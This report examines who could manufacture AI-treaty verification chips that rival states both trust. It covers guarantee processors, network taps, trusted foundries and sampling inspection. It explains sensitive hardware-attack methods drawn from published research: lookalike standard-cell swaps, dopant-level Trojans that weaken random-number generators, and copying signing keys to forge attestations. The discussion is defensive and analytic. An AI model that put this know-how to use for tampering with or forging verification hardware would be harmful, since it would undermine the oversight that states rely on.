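# Who Should Manufacture Verification Chips That Rival States Must Both Trust

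## What a verification chip does and how a chip is made

A verification chip is a small security chip, placed in or near the hardware that runs AI systems, that produces evidence of how the owner uses that hardware. Researchers have proposed such chips so that states could check one another's compliance with an international agreement on AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that reaching an agreement at all can depend on being able to check it.

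Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Training takes place in data centres that hold thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations for AI. Foreign inspectors could read the logs and code to check compliance, but they would also see the host's most valuable models, its customers' data and perhaps its military work. A third party that both states trusted could inspect everything and report only whether the limit had been kept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a body as extremely difficult to find or create, and proposes that a chip do its job. But each state has reason to distrust a chip made in the other's factories.

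In the literature, the Prover is the party that must show it keeps the rules, and the Verifier is the party that checks. In a treaty between two AI powers, each state is the Prover in its own data centres and the Verifier in its rival's.

### Measuring, checking and signing

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which would put each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list what it could measure: the accelerator's memory contents, the instructions it receives, its traffic with other accelerators, its built-in performance counters and its power use. Power use is a useful cross-check because an owner can hardly falsify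 it without altering the hardware.

The processor then compares the measurements with a rule stored as a program. For a limit on training, the guarantee processors on all the accelerators in a run would exchange encrypted messages, combine their counts of arithmetic operations and compare the total with the limit. They would send a statement out of the data centre that training the model took fewer operations than permitted, without revealing the exact count.

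Finally, the processor signs the statement. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed that message. Engineers call a device's signed statement about itself an attestation. An attestation can be trusted only if the key stays secret and the circuit that uses it does not sign false statements. The enclosure therefore erases the key when it detects tampering, and designers can add a mechanism that also destroys the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses on it.

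How much computing the chip must do depends on the rule it verifies. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, which requires about 1/192 of Blackwell's speed. A chip that only fingerprints and signs data could be far less powerful, and more factories could make it. A guarantee processor built into the accelerator is hard to bypass, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with one would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. A separate chip, fitted into a spare expansion slot or in place of the network card, could arrive sooner, though an attacker could detach it more easily. It also leaves the choice of factory open, whereas a built-in processor has to come from the accelerator's factory.

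A network tap gathers evidence outside the accelerators by copying the traffic on a data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps on every link between a cluster and the outside world. A processor in the tap computes a hash of each group of data packets. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice matches no other data and does not reveal the data it was computed from. The Verifier receives only the hashes, and the Prover keeps the data. Later the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover must feed the matching data into a secure computing facility. The facility checks the data against the hashes and repeats the declared computation to see whether it gives the same output.

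Random sampling limits how much checking this requires. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges give the Verifier a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, however much traffic the cluster handles. The tap cannot detect secret work whose results never leave the building.

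No verification chip for an AI treaty is in production. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the idea, set a target of the end of 2025 for chips that could give flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite one prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of power. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, still listed flexHEG claims among those that require research and development.

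Taps are at a similar stage. Cankaya and colleagues published a design in June 2026 and wrote that it still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built hardware that does parts of the job at full speed. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, refers to a 2026 prototype by the engineering firm Amodo that uses existing network processors to limit the bandwidth of a tray of servers. The prototype is working hardware, but it addresses a narrower problem and does not settle whose chips a rival could trust.

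### What each side fears

The Verifier fears forged reports. The hardware is in the Prover's buildings, and if the Prover's factories also made the chip, they could have built in a way to leave some work uncounted. Copying the chip's secret key would be simpler. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the blockchain infrastructure company Flashbots, explains that anyone with a copy of the key can sign any report on an ordinary computer, and the signature will match the genuine chip's entry in the register of public keys. The Verifier would keep receiving reports that appeared valid, even though nobody was measuring the machine they described.

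The Prover fears the chip itself because a guarantee processor has access to everything that enters and leaves an accelerator. That includes the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and what a rival would most like to steal. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that when a device under the Verifier's control processes such data, a leak of fewer than ten bits can have consequences.

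The Prover also fears that its chips could be shut down, and some proposals explicitly include a way to do this. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes many small circuits spread through an accelerator, each of which lets the chip run only with a freshly signed licence. Whoever signs the licences can stop the chips by refusing to sign new ones. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor may block an accelerator that has missed a regular firmware update, due for example every three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a quorum of states could control the rules, and they keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. These safeguards work only if the factory builds the circuit as designed.

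Which fear is greater depends on who makes the chip. The Verifier risks forgery if the Prover makes it, and the Prover risks spying and sabotage if the Verifier does. A factory in a third country may worry both states, since either rival could have bribed or infiltrated it.

### From design code to delivered chip

A chip passes through many hands, and at each step the design changes form.

Engineers first write the chip's logic as text in a language such as Verilog, where a single line might state that an output switches off whenever inputs A and B are both on, or C and D are both on. Other engineers can read the design in this form and look for flaws. The design team has access to the whole design, and outside vendors supply some of its blocks ready-made.

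Software next translates the text into a netlist, a list of the chip's gates and the connections between them. The gates are ready-made pieces called standard cells. They come with the process design kit, the rules and building blocks that a foundry (a factory that makes chips from customers' designs) gives designers for one of its processes. Other software then places every cell and routes every wire to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of each layer of the chip. Some owners do this work themselves, while others send their code or netlist to a design house. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, notes that the design house can be the first outsider with full access to the design. The design house usually also adds test circuits that let a tester examine the chip's internal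 state. These circuits help find faulty chips, but they could also be used to read secrets.

The foundry receives the chip's complete layout, which is used to make masks, patterned plates that each print one layer of the design. The foundry uses the masks to build the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the chip. Foundry staff therefore have both the full layout and physical control of the silicon, which would let a dishonest foundry insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that most chip design companies own no factory and rely on foundries abroad, especially for the most advanced process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology).

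The wafers then go to an assembly and test house, which cuts them into single chips, seals each chip in a package with electrical contacts and tests it. Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip between the foundry and the buyer.

The chip gets its secret key at some point during manufacturing. Flashbots places this step right after fabrication, but a manufacturer can also do it during testing or after packaging. In a common method, someone generates the key outside the chip, burns it into the chip's fuses, and can keep a copy. The matching public key goes into the register that others later use to check the chip's signatures.

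To deliver a chip for a treaty, another firm first mounts it on a board and fits the protective enclosure to make a finished verification module. Carriers and warehouses handle the module before technicians install it in the Prover's data centre, where it stays for years in the possession of the party it is meant to check.

Commercial work on supply-chain security fits this situation poorly in one respect. Sisejkovic and colleagues treat every contact between the design and an outsider as a vulnerability, but they assume that the design's owner is honest. Rival states have no owner whom both accept as honest, so the designer is as suspect as the foundry, and the code needs checking as well as the silicon.

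### Four tests for any arrangement

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the defences available from design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. An arrangement for making verification chips may therefore protect well against one danger and badly against another. Four questions help compare these arrangements, and each corresponds to one of the 25 design goals that Petrie and Aarne set for flexHEG.

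1. Does it stop forged reports? The matching goal is a system free of deliberate flaws through which insiders could get round the guarantees. An arrangement can pass without making forgery impossible. Cankaya assumes that a state in a treaty wants to cheat unseen, so that it holds back once the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of exposure exceeds the expected gain. A forger also has to escape other kinds of evidence: Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification, among them whistleblowers and national intelligence.

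2. Does it stop leaks? Petrie and Aarne require that the system have no back doors for surveillance or control, so this question takes in remote shutdown as well as theft of secrets.

3. Does it convince both sides and outsiders? A chip may be perfectly honest and still useless, if only its maker has grounds to believe in it. Petrie and Aarne accordingly ask that third parties be able to verify the system. Outsiders matter most in a dispute. A failed check can come from cheating, from faulty software or from a stray cosmic ray, and other governments will have to judge which explanation to believe.

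4. Can it supply enough chips in time? Cankaya and colleagues design for clusters of 100,000 accelerators and more. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for deployment at scale by 2027, before data centres built in the current boom lock in hardware without it. Cankaya asks for deployment within weeks or months, which rules out any arrangement that must first build a factory, unless the states begin building long before they sign.

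## What a dishonest manufacturer could change, and how sampling could reveal it

A dishonest factory could depart in several ways from the design that both states approved. Some changes are much harder to see than others, and a change may affect every chip or only a few.

### Added and exchanged logic

The most obvious change is to add circuitry, such as a block that hands control of the chip to whoever sends it a secret signal. Extra circuitry takes up room and needs wiring, so a laboratory can look for it by opening the chip, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the layout. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, write that this usually finds additional transistors and wires very reliably. The process is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip.

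A factory could make a subtler change by swapping one standard cell for another of the same width, which adds nothing to the chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, tested how hard such a swap is to see. They used published microscope images of four real chips, made at process nodes from 90 nm to 28 nm, to compare cells that had the same width but different functions. At every node they found pairs that looked alike, mostly a gate and its logical opposite. They then used such pairs to design a back door that gives a program running on Ibex, an open-source processor core, privileges it should not have. In a verification chip, a similar back door could let an intruder change the measurements before the chip signs them. A single employee with access to the design files could make the swap, and the rest of the factory would manufacture the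 chip without knowing it had been altered.

Designers can find the lookalike pairs by examining the cell library, and can avoid using them with little effect on area or speed. Dorschel and colleagues also developed an image comparison that caught every cell an earlier team had deliberately swapped in the four chips, but they assumed an attacker who can only exchange cells from the factory's own library. They write that no practical defence is feasible against a factory free to change anything.

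### Changes that leave the drawing intact

A transistor's electrical behaviour depends on dopants, which are atoms the factory adds to chosen spots in the silicon. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing the dopants in a few transistors can hold a gate's output constant while the wires and all other visible layers still match the design. Both of their demonstrations are relevant to verification chips.

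"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" describes an altered random-number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The unaltered generator produces numbers with 2^128 possible values, far too many to guess. In the tested version, anyone who knew about the change would have only 2^32 possibilities to try, about 4.3 billion. The generator still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests for randomness. If a verification chip drew its signing key from such a generator, the maker could test each possibility against the public key in the treaty's register until one matched, a search that an ordinary computer can finish. The maker could then forge the chip's reports without ever having copied its key.

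The other demonstration altered part of an encryption circuit. In simulation, the altered circuit gave correct answers, but anyone who knew what to look for could work out the secret key from its power consumption. A Prover has the chip in its own building, so it could measure the power for as long as it liked.

In 2014, Becker and colleagues thought that a dedicated laboratory might identify the dopants, but that doing so across millions of small transistors seemed impractical. Dorschel and colleagues have since reported that electron microscopes can make differences in dopants visible, though good images of a whole chip would be costly and difficult to obtain. An inspector may therefore be able to see such a change, but could afford to look for it in only a few chips.

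Cheaper electrical tests compare the power use or timing of a suspect chip with those of a reference chip, but they typically miss a Trojan that is more than a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the whole circuit. They also need a reference chip that someone has already shown to be free of Trojans, which requires inspecting it under a microscope.

### Substituted chips and copied keys

A dishonest manufacturer could also leave the approved design unchanged but put a different die (the bare piece of silicon) in the package. Criminals already sell counterfeit chips for profit. Becker and colleagues cite the broker VisionTech, which US prosecutors charged in 2010 with selling counterfeits, many of them destined for uses such as train brakes and missile control systems. An inspector can easily recognise a wholly different die under a microscope, but only after opening a package that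 contains one.

No amount of sampling can reveal a copied key, because the chip itself is exactly what its designers intended. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the Flashbots forum, therefore treats copied secrets as a separate problem from Trojans.

Nearly everything known about hardware Trojans comes from researchers who built or simulated their own. Becker and colleagues knew of none reported in practice. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* describes Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 claim that Chinese spies had planted back doors in motherboards, which the alleged victims firmly denied, and notes that most such reports end in a similar exchange of claim and denial. This record is poor evidence of what states have done in secret, but it suggests that a state accusing its rival of a treaty violation would need physical evidence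 that other governments could examine.

Because no single technique is enough, Ilhan and colleagues argue for overlapping defences. They would sort chips into tiers by how much harm a compromise would do, and put the most effort into the top tier. A verification chip surely belongs there, since the evidence about many other chips depends on it. The parties to a treaty could reasonably pay to dismantle verification chips at a rate that no one would accept for accelerators, which are far more expensive. Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral authorities to do the checking, and ways for factories to share production data without exposing trade secrets.

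### One altered mask or a few altered wafers

The number of chips an inspector must open depends on where the factory made the change. If it altered a mask, every chip printed from that mask carries the alteration. The same is true of changes to dopants, because factories also apply dopants through masks. An inspector whose methods can recognise the change therefore needs to open only one chip from the run to detect it. Opening a hundred more would mainly guard against laboratory mistakes.

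A careful cheat would alter only a few chips to reduce the risk of being caught. The factory could make a second set of masks and use it for a few wafers, process a few wafers differently at one step, or rework single chips after manufacture. Almost all the chips would be unaltered, and even a perfect inspection of one of those would not reveal the others. Only a sample drawn from the finished chips has a chance of including an altered one.

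Selective tampering creates its own difficulties for a dishonest manufacturer. Dorschel and colleagues observe that attacks on the manufacturing process often require noticeable departures from normal practice or more accomplices. One person can swap the design files, but someone has to schedule a secret batch, keep it separate and make sure it reaches the right customer.

### The arithmetic of sampling

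Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose randomly sampling a small share of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. Inspectors would test each sampled device with many unusual inputs, check that it disables itself when someone tampers with it, and compare detailed images of its chip with the design.

The calculation works like the one for sampling a network tap's records, except that *p* is now the chance that inspectors select any given chip, and *n* is the number of bad chips. Each bad chip escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the selections are independent, all *n* escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that inspectors select at least one is

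1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Aarne and Petrie also use this formula, although they mislabel it in a footnote as the probability of sampling no bad chips. The table gives the chance of sampling at least one bad chip at three inspection rates.

| Bad chips | 1 in 1,000 inspected | 1 in 100 inspected | 1 in 10 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
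| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If inspectors sample one chip in every thousand, a manufacturer that slips in 1,000 bad chips has a better than one in three chance of escaping detection. Inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching it only if there are about 3,000 bad chips.

Sampling works much better when the cheat must corrupt many chips. Suppose a treaty covers 100,000 verification chips and a state must corrupt a tenth of them to hide a forbidden training run. Inspectors who open 30 chips at random have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding a bad one, so a modest laboratory is enough to detect cheating on that scale.

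The calculation assumes that the laboratory recognises every bad chip it opens. If it recognises only half of them, the effective rate of inspection halves. When inspectors sample one chip in a thousand, their chance of catching a batch of 1,000 bad chips then falls from 63 to 39 per cent. If the laboratory cannot see the change at all, as with lookalike cells under an ordinary electron microscope, the chance is zero however many chips it opens. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could reserve the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, for part of the sample. If they imaged one sampled chip in ten, they would have a 9.5 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 chips with a change that only imaging reveals.

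### When one bad chip is enough

The number of compromised chips a cheat needs depends on the aim. Aarne and Petrie estimate that evading rules on AI development would take a large number. A few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or running a model, though only on a small scale, and extracting a powerful model may take only one.

If only one chip is bad (*n* = 1), the formula reduces to *p*, the fraction of chips inspected. Inspecting one chip in a thousand catches it 0.1 per cent of the time, and the only way to raise that figure is to open more chips. For a 90 per cent chance, inspectors would have to destroy nine chips for every one that went into service, so the manufacturer would have to make a million chips to supply a treaty that needed 100,000.

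Sampling therefore protects the Verifier well against large-scale forgery but does very little to protect the Prover against the theft of a model. Deterrence hardly helps the Prover either, because the chance of exposure is so small that a state would gain by planting the chip unless its losses from being caught were more than a thousand times the value of the stolen model.

Aarne and Petrie would also assign chips to customers at random, so nobody could steer a corrupted batch to a chosen buyer. This works best when there are many buyers. If two rival states share the output equally, a single bad chip has an even chance of going to the state its maker wants to spy on. Random assignment still makes it harder to reach a particular building or machine, which matters if only a few sites hold the most valuable models.

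If inspectors could examine chips without destroying them, they could check every chip. X-ray imaging is the obvious candidate, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, it so far either needs a particle accelerator as its source or lacks the necessary resolution. At an event that NIST (2026) hosted, Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a way to detect tampering during manufacture using data recorded on the production line. This could cover every wafer, but the data would come from the factory under suspicion unless the inspectors controlled the instruments. For now, a Prover that fears a single bad chip has to limit what any verification chip can send out of the building.

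### Who picks, and when

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem with their measuring instruments. The host fears that an instrument will reveal secrets about its warheads, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to give false results. Once an instrument has been near a warhead, the host may never let the inspectors examine it.

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a way round this. The host presents several identical copies of the instrument. The visitors randomly choose one to use for the measurement and another to take home, where they have the time and access to take it apart completely. The host doesn't know in advance which copy will go where, so it cannot rig the one in use and keep the other clean. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear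 warhead verification* (2016) applies the same idea to neutron detectors. The host makes a collection, and the inspector picks some for use and can take the rest home to check.

Sampling works better for instruments than it would for chips. If the host makes ten copies of an instrument and rigs one, and the visitors use one copy and dismantle the other nine, the rigged copy goes undetected only if it happens to be the one in use, a one-in-ten chance. Inspectors can dismantle nine of the ten because they need only one working instrument, whereas an AI treaty needs many thousands of working chips.

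The order of events matters as much as the choice. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) notes that both parties typically want to be the last to examine the instrument in private. In its solution, the two sides design the instrument together, and the host examines several copies until it is satisfied that none will leak. The visitors then choose which copy to use and which to take away, and both sides seal the spares. The host has already approved every copy, so it does not care which one the visitors pick, and they pick too late for the host to prepare.

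Arms control treaties have followed a looser procedure. Under the START treaty of 1991, the inspecting side brought its own radiation detectors. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required it first to provide one of nearly every item for the host to buy or examine. The inspecting side chose that unit itself, so the host could learn little about the others from it. The host was therefore also allowed to partly dismantle each later set without damaging it. Up to three sets then stayed at the point of entry in tamper-proof containers, and arriving inspectors chose one, which protected the inspectors against tampering in storage. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes a similar practice under New START, the successor treaty that expired in February 2026, in which the inspecting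 side sent copies 30 days ahead and the host had eight hours for its examination.

An inspector with eight hours and a screwdriver might be able to check a simple neutron counter but would learn almost nothing about a chip. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) argue that current techniques cannot confirm that millions of transistors at a scale of about 50 nm contain no undeclared logic. They built their own measuring circuit from about 500 separate parts, each large enough to check individually. Ruling out any undeclared logic is a stricter standard than that of Dorschel and colleagues, who looked for exchanged cells and found the ones that an earlier team had planted. A verification chip has to do cryptography at speed, so its designers cannot build it from 500 separate parts, and its inspectors will have to settle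 for finding likely changes instead of ruling out all of them.

The party that distrusts the factory should choose which verification chips to open. That is the Verifier if the Prover's factory made them, and the Prover if the Verifier's factory did. If both states distrust the factory, each needs its own random sample and laboratory. Whoever chooses should do so after the factory has finished its work on the chips, because a sample provides no evidence about what happens to them later. MacArthur and colleagues stress that the copy in use and the copy under examination must both stay unchanged after selection, which is hard to ensure inside the host's facility. They also warn that small items are harder to keep track of. This is a concern for verification chips, which are very small and stay with the Prover for years.

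Even with two laboratories, other governments may not know whom to believe. The workshop notes on the Flashbots forum point out that a buyer who samples its own chips convinces nobody else, since it may be colluding with the manufacturer. The notes propose registering every chip publicly, selecting the sample with a public source of random numbers and publishing the results. The organisers could also plant chips they know are bad to catch laboratories that do not inspect properly. Inspection destroys the chip and perhaps also the means of proving which registered chip the fragments came from, so a laboratory that reports a Trojan may have trouble showing that it did not invent one. The workshop did not resolve this problem, but one suggestion was to carry out the analysis in public, much as officials recount votes in a disputed election.

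## National trusted foundries: the US programme and its limits abroad

A state that distrusts foreign factories can have its chips made at home by companies it has vetted. The US Department of Defense has had its most sensitive chips made this way for more than twenty years under its Trusted Foundry programme. A state that had to make its own verification chips would probably start with something similar.

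According to *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program*, the US Department of Defense adopted a strategy in October 2003 that made trust a minimum requirement for its chips. In January 2004 it began work on a rule requiring the most critical military systems to use custom chips only from trusted foundries. Chesebrough (2023), in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, dates the trusted foundry programme to 2003 and describes it as a joint effort with the National Security Agency. IBM was the programme's first foundry.

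### What accreditation checks

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), an agency of the department, decides which companies count as trusted. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists the services it accredits, including chip design, mask making, wafer manufacture, packaging, testing, brokering and combining several customers' designs on one wafer. A chip can therefore stay with accredited companies from design to delivery.

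In a later talk with the same title, Chesebrough (2024), a contractor who promotes the programme, lists what the agency looks for. The premises and staff need security clearances. The company needs a quality system, controls on its manufacturing process and a plan for the chain of custody, the record of who held each item and when. Internal and external auditors check that the company follows these procedures. According to the 2023 talk, suppliers also log materials and people and keep the work within someone's line of sight. DMEA reviews every accreditation once a year.

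The government also examines foreign ownership before it clears a site for secret work. A chip plant in Minnesota first received Category 1A accreditation, the highest level, in 2010. DMEA accredited it again in 2017, when its present operator, SkyWater, was founded, according to Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology*.

An early version of the Trusted Foundry Program website reported 49 accredited suppliers. By September 2023, 83 suppliers, 16 of them foundries, offered a total of 193 accredited services. Chen and Shen also give a total of 83 suppliers in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms; Taiwan chipmakers seek indirect orders*.

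### Which chips the rule covers

The current rule is DoD Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (Department of Defense, 2024). Under it, buyers must use a DMEA-accredited supplier for chips designed and made specially for a critical system or a particular military use. Critical systems include nuclear weapons, missile defence and any other system where a loss of secrecy, integrity or availability would have a high impact. If no accredited supplier is available, the head of the military department or agency concerned may approve another source after weighing the risks.

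Most military chips fall outside this rule because they are ordinary commercial products. At the request of Congress, Coleman, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, assembled a panel of 27 experts from government, universities, and the defence and chip industries. The panel found that the department buys the vast majority of its chips outside the trusted supply chain and cannot afford its own factories (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*).

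### The sale of IBM's factories

For its first decade the programme had only one source of leading-edge chips, IBM. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi government investment fund, 1.5 billion dollars to take over its chip business. Coleman's panel cites the payment as a sign of how difficult the industry's economics are. The security clearances and audits that had protected the department against spies could not stop IBM from leaving the business.

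The department kept its access by working with the new owner. In September 2023 it awarded GlobalFoundries a contract with a ten-year ordering period and a ceiling of 3.127 billion dollars, according to Defense Daily's *Contract Award*. The Trusted Access Program Office, which manages the contract for DMEA, says it has yearly options through 2033. The ceiling limits total orders and is a poor guide to how much the department will spend. The first order was for about 17 million dollars, and HigherGov's *HQ072723D0003-HQ072726FE051* (2026) records an order in April 2026 for up to 26.5 million.

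The most advanced accredited process Coleman's panel identified was GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process, which DMEA accredited in March 2023. At the time, the department had no plan to accredit anything newer, although commercial factories were already making 3 nm chips. One of IBM's former plants, at East Fishkill in New York, has since passed to a third owner, onsemi. I-Connect007 reports that DMEA has accredited it at the highest level, but the plant now specialises in power components and image sensors, which are not the technology the government wanted from it.

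### Checking data instead of people

The programme could not supply a new chip that the department needed for military GPS receivers, because no accredited supplier had a good enough process. Senior officials refused an exemption, so the engineers worked out how to use an ordinary commercial foundry safely. They kept the secret military functions out of the design, so that the foundry would never see them, and planned to add them after manufacture. Coleman's panel found that getting access to the technology this way took more than two years.

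This experience led to an approach called quantifiable assurance, in which independent analysts search a factory's manufacturing records and the chip's design files for signs of tampering. Chip factories already measure almost everything they do, because small variations ruin chips. An unexplained delay might mean that someone had time to interfere with a batch of wafers. The analysts would also look into a batch that went through different process settings from its neighbours, or a factory that made more chips than the customer ordered.

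The department tested the idea on three military chips, two made by Intel and one by GlobalFoundries. Design began in November 2021 and the factories finished the wafers in May 2023. Nearly all the data the analysts wanted already existed, but each company supplied it in a different form and most of the reporting was manual. Getting companies to share proprietary data was a major obstacle. When Coleman's panel reported in August 2023, the analysts had made a preliminary assessment of the design data and were still working on the manufacturing data.

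The panel objected first to the name "quantifiable assurance", concluding that people can evaluate assurance from evidence but cannot measure it. It also rejected the idea that the department had to choose between the two methods. The Trusted Foundry programme relies on trusting people and mainly protects secrets, while quantifiable assurance relies on trusting data and mainly detects alterations. The most sensitive chips need both, because the Trusted Foundry programme assumes that good commercial practice prevents tampering and does not check the chips for it. The panel thought it reasonable to assume that staff with clearances had not subverted manufacturing, but "impossible to prove".

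The panel also thought that the department had concentrated on protecting the factory, although design, packaging, testing and configuration were much riskier. It rated the making of masks and wafers as the least vulnerable part of a modern chip's life, since an adversary would find it extremely difficult to change anything there without detection.

This finding does not carry over easily to a treaty. The panel considered how an adversary might corrupt a commercial factory serving the United States. Under a treaty, the suspect may be the factory's own government, which could have the cooperation of the factory's managers and access to the records that would otherwise expose a change. The warning about design, packaging and testing still applies, because a hostile government could interfere at those stages too.

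### Policy since 2023

US policy has moved towards the panel's view. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (Instruction 5200.50), which took effect in June 2025, lets military buyers use an accredited supplier, "evidence-based assurance", or another method that the head of their organisation approves after considering the risks. "Evidence-based assurance" replaces the word the panel objected to. Using an accredited supplier now counts as one piece of evidence, alongside test results and the chip's own security features. Buyers of custom chips must still use an accredited supplier when one is available.

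In March 2026, DMEA's *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* (2026) asked foundries which processes they could offer, giving 7 nm as an example. It also asked whether they had an accredited production line for secret work, but stated that this was not required. The agency then invited bids for contracts with a shared ceiling of 500 million dollars. Bidders must run foundries in the continental United States, according to GovConWire's *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*. GovContractFinder's *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* (2026) gives the revised deadline as 6 August 2026.

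The department is also paying for access to Intel's most advanced factories. Intel (2026) announced in July that a defence programme to develop leading-edge manufacturing in the United States was complete and had produced validated prototypes. A follow-on programme, Secure Enclave, is worth up to 3 billion dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out the defense program that paid Nvidia and others*. These programmes widen the choice of factories for US military chips, but the factories are all under US jurisdiction.

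### Why a rival would not be convinced

Accreditation works because one government has power over everyone involved. US officials can investigate the staff, inspect the plant, read the records and withdraw the accreditation, and US courts can imprison an employee who betrays a secret. China would see these same powers as a threat, because the officials who vet the foundry could ask it to alter chips made for a treaty with China, and employees with clearances would be legally required to keep the change secret. China could learn from DMEA accreditation only that the US government was satisfied with the foundry.

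Secrecy adds to the difficulty. An accredited supplier keeps designs from unauthorised people, who for classified work include any Chinese engineer. But China would have to study a verification chip's design and compare finished chips with it. The United States could leave the design unclassified and still use an accredited foundry, though Chinese inspectors would then need access to a site whose security rules are meant to keep them out.

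If an accredited US foundry made all the verification chips for both countries, the United States would have little reason to fear forged reports or leaks, while China would be exposed to both. A Chinese foundry would reverse these positions.

Other governments would be in only a slightly better position than China. Coleman's panel suggested that the department could also buy from factories in Europe, Japan and Taiwan, so allies might accept US methods and even help apply them. A country outside the alliance could not repeat the checks.

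The model is strongest on supply, because the factories already exist and the department has contracts to order from them. A 12 nm process should be ample for a chip that only fingerprints and signs data, but it is less clearly ample for the more powerful guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne describe.

Quantifiable assurance looks more promising for a treaty, because production records could in principle persuade someone who does not trust the factory's staff. But a factory could falsify its records to deceive an inspector, and the US government has had trouble obtaining complete data even from its own contractors. The companies designing the GPS chip were required to hand over all their design files, but they left out critical blocks because of licensing terms and confidentiality agreements, so the department's reviewers could not fully rebuild the design to check it. Chinese reviewers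 would face the same commercial objections as well as US export controls.

Some of the programme's methods would still be useful to a treaty if both states applied them. China would have more reason to trust line-of-sight monitoring and custody logs if Chinese inspectors did the watching. A national foundry could also make one chip of a pair and the rival state the other, so that neither state had to trust the other's factory.

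### China's list of approved processors

China has its own system for deciding which chips are safe for official use. In December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body, published its first list of processors and operating systems rated "safe and reliable". All 18 processors came from Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that government bodies had instructions to favour products on the list, and that the evaluators considered how much of the design and production took place in China.

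The Chinese centre rates products, whereas DMEA accredits companies. Both systems have the same weakness abroad because they rely on a government's judgement of suppliers within its own reach. A place on the Chinese list would give Washington no more reason to trust a chip than DMEA accreditation would give Beijing.

### Laws against the rival's chips

Both governments also restrict chips from each other's companies. Section 5949 of the US defence authorisation act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying products or services that contain chips from certain Chinese companies. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) names them as SMIC, which makes chips to customers' designs, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The US secretaries of commerce and defence can add other companies with ties to the Chinese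 government.

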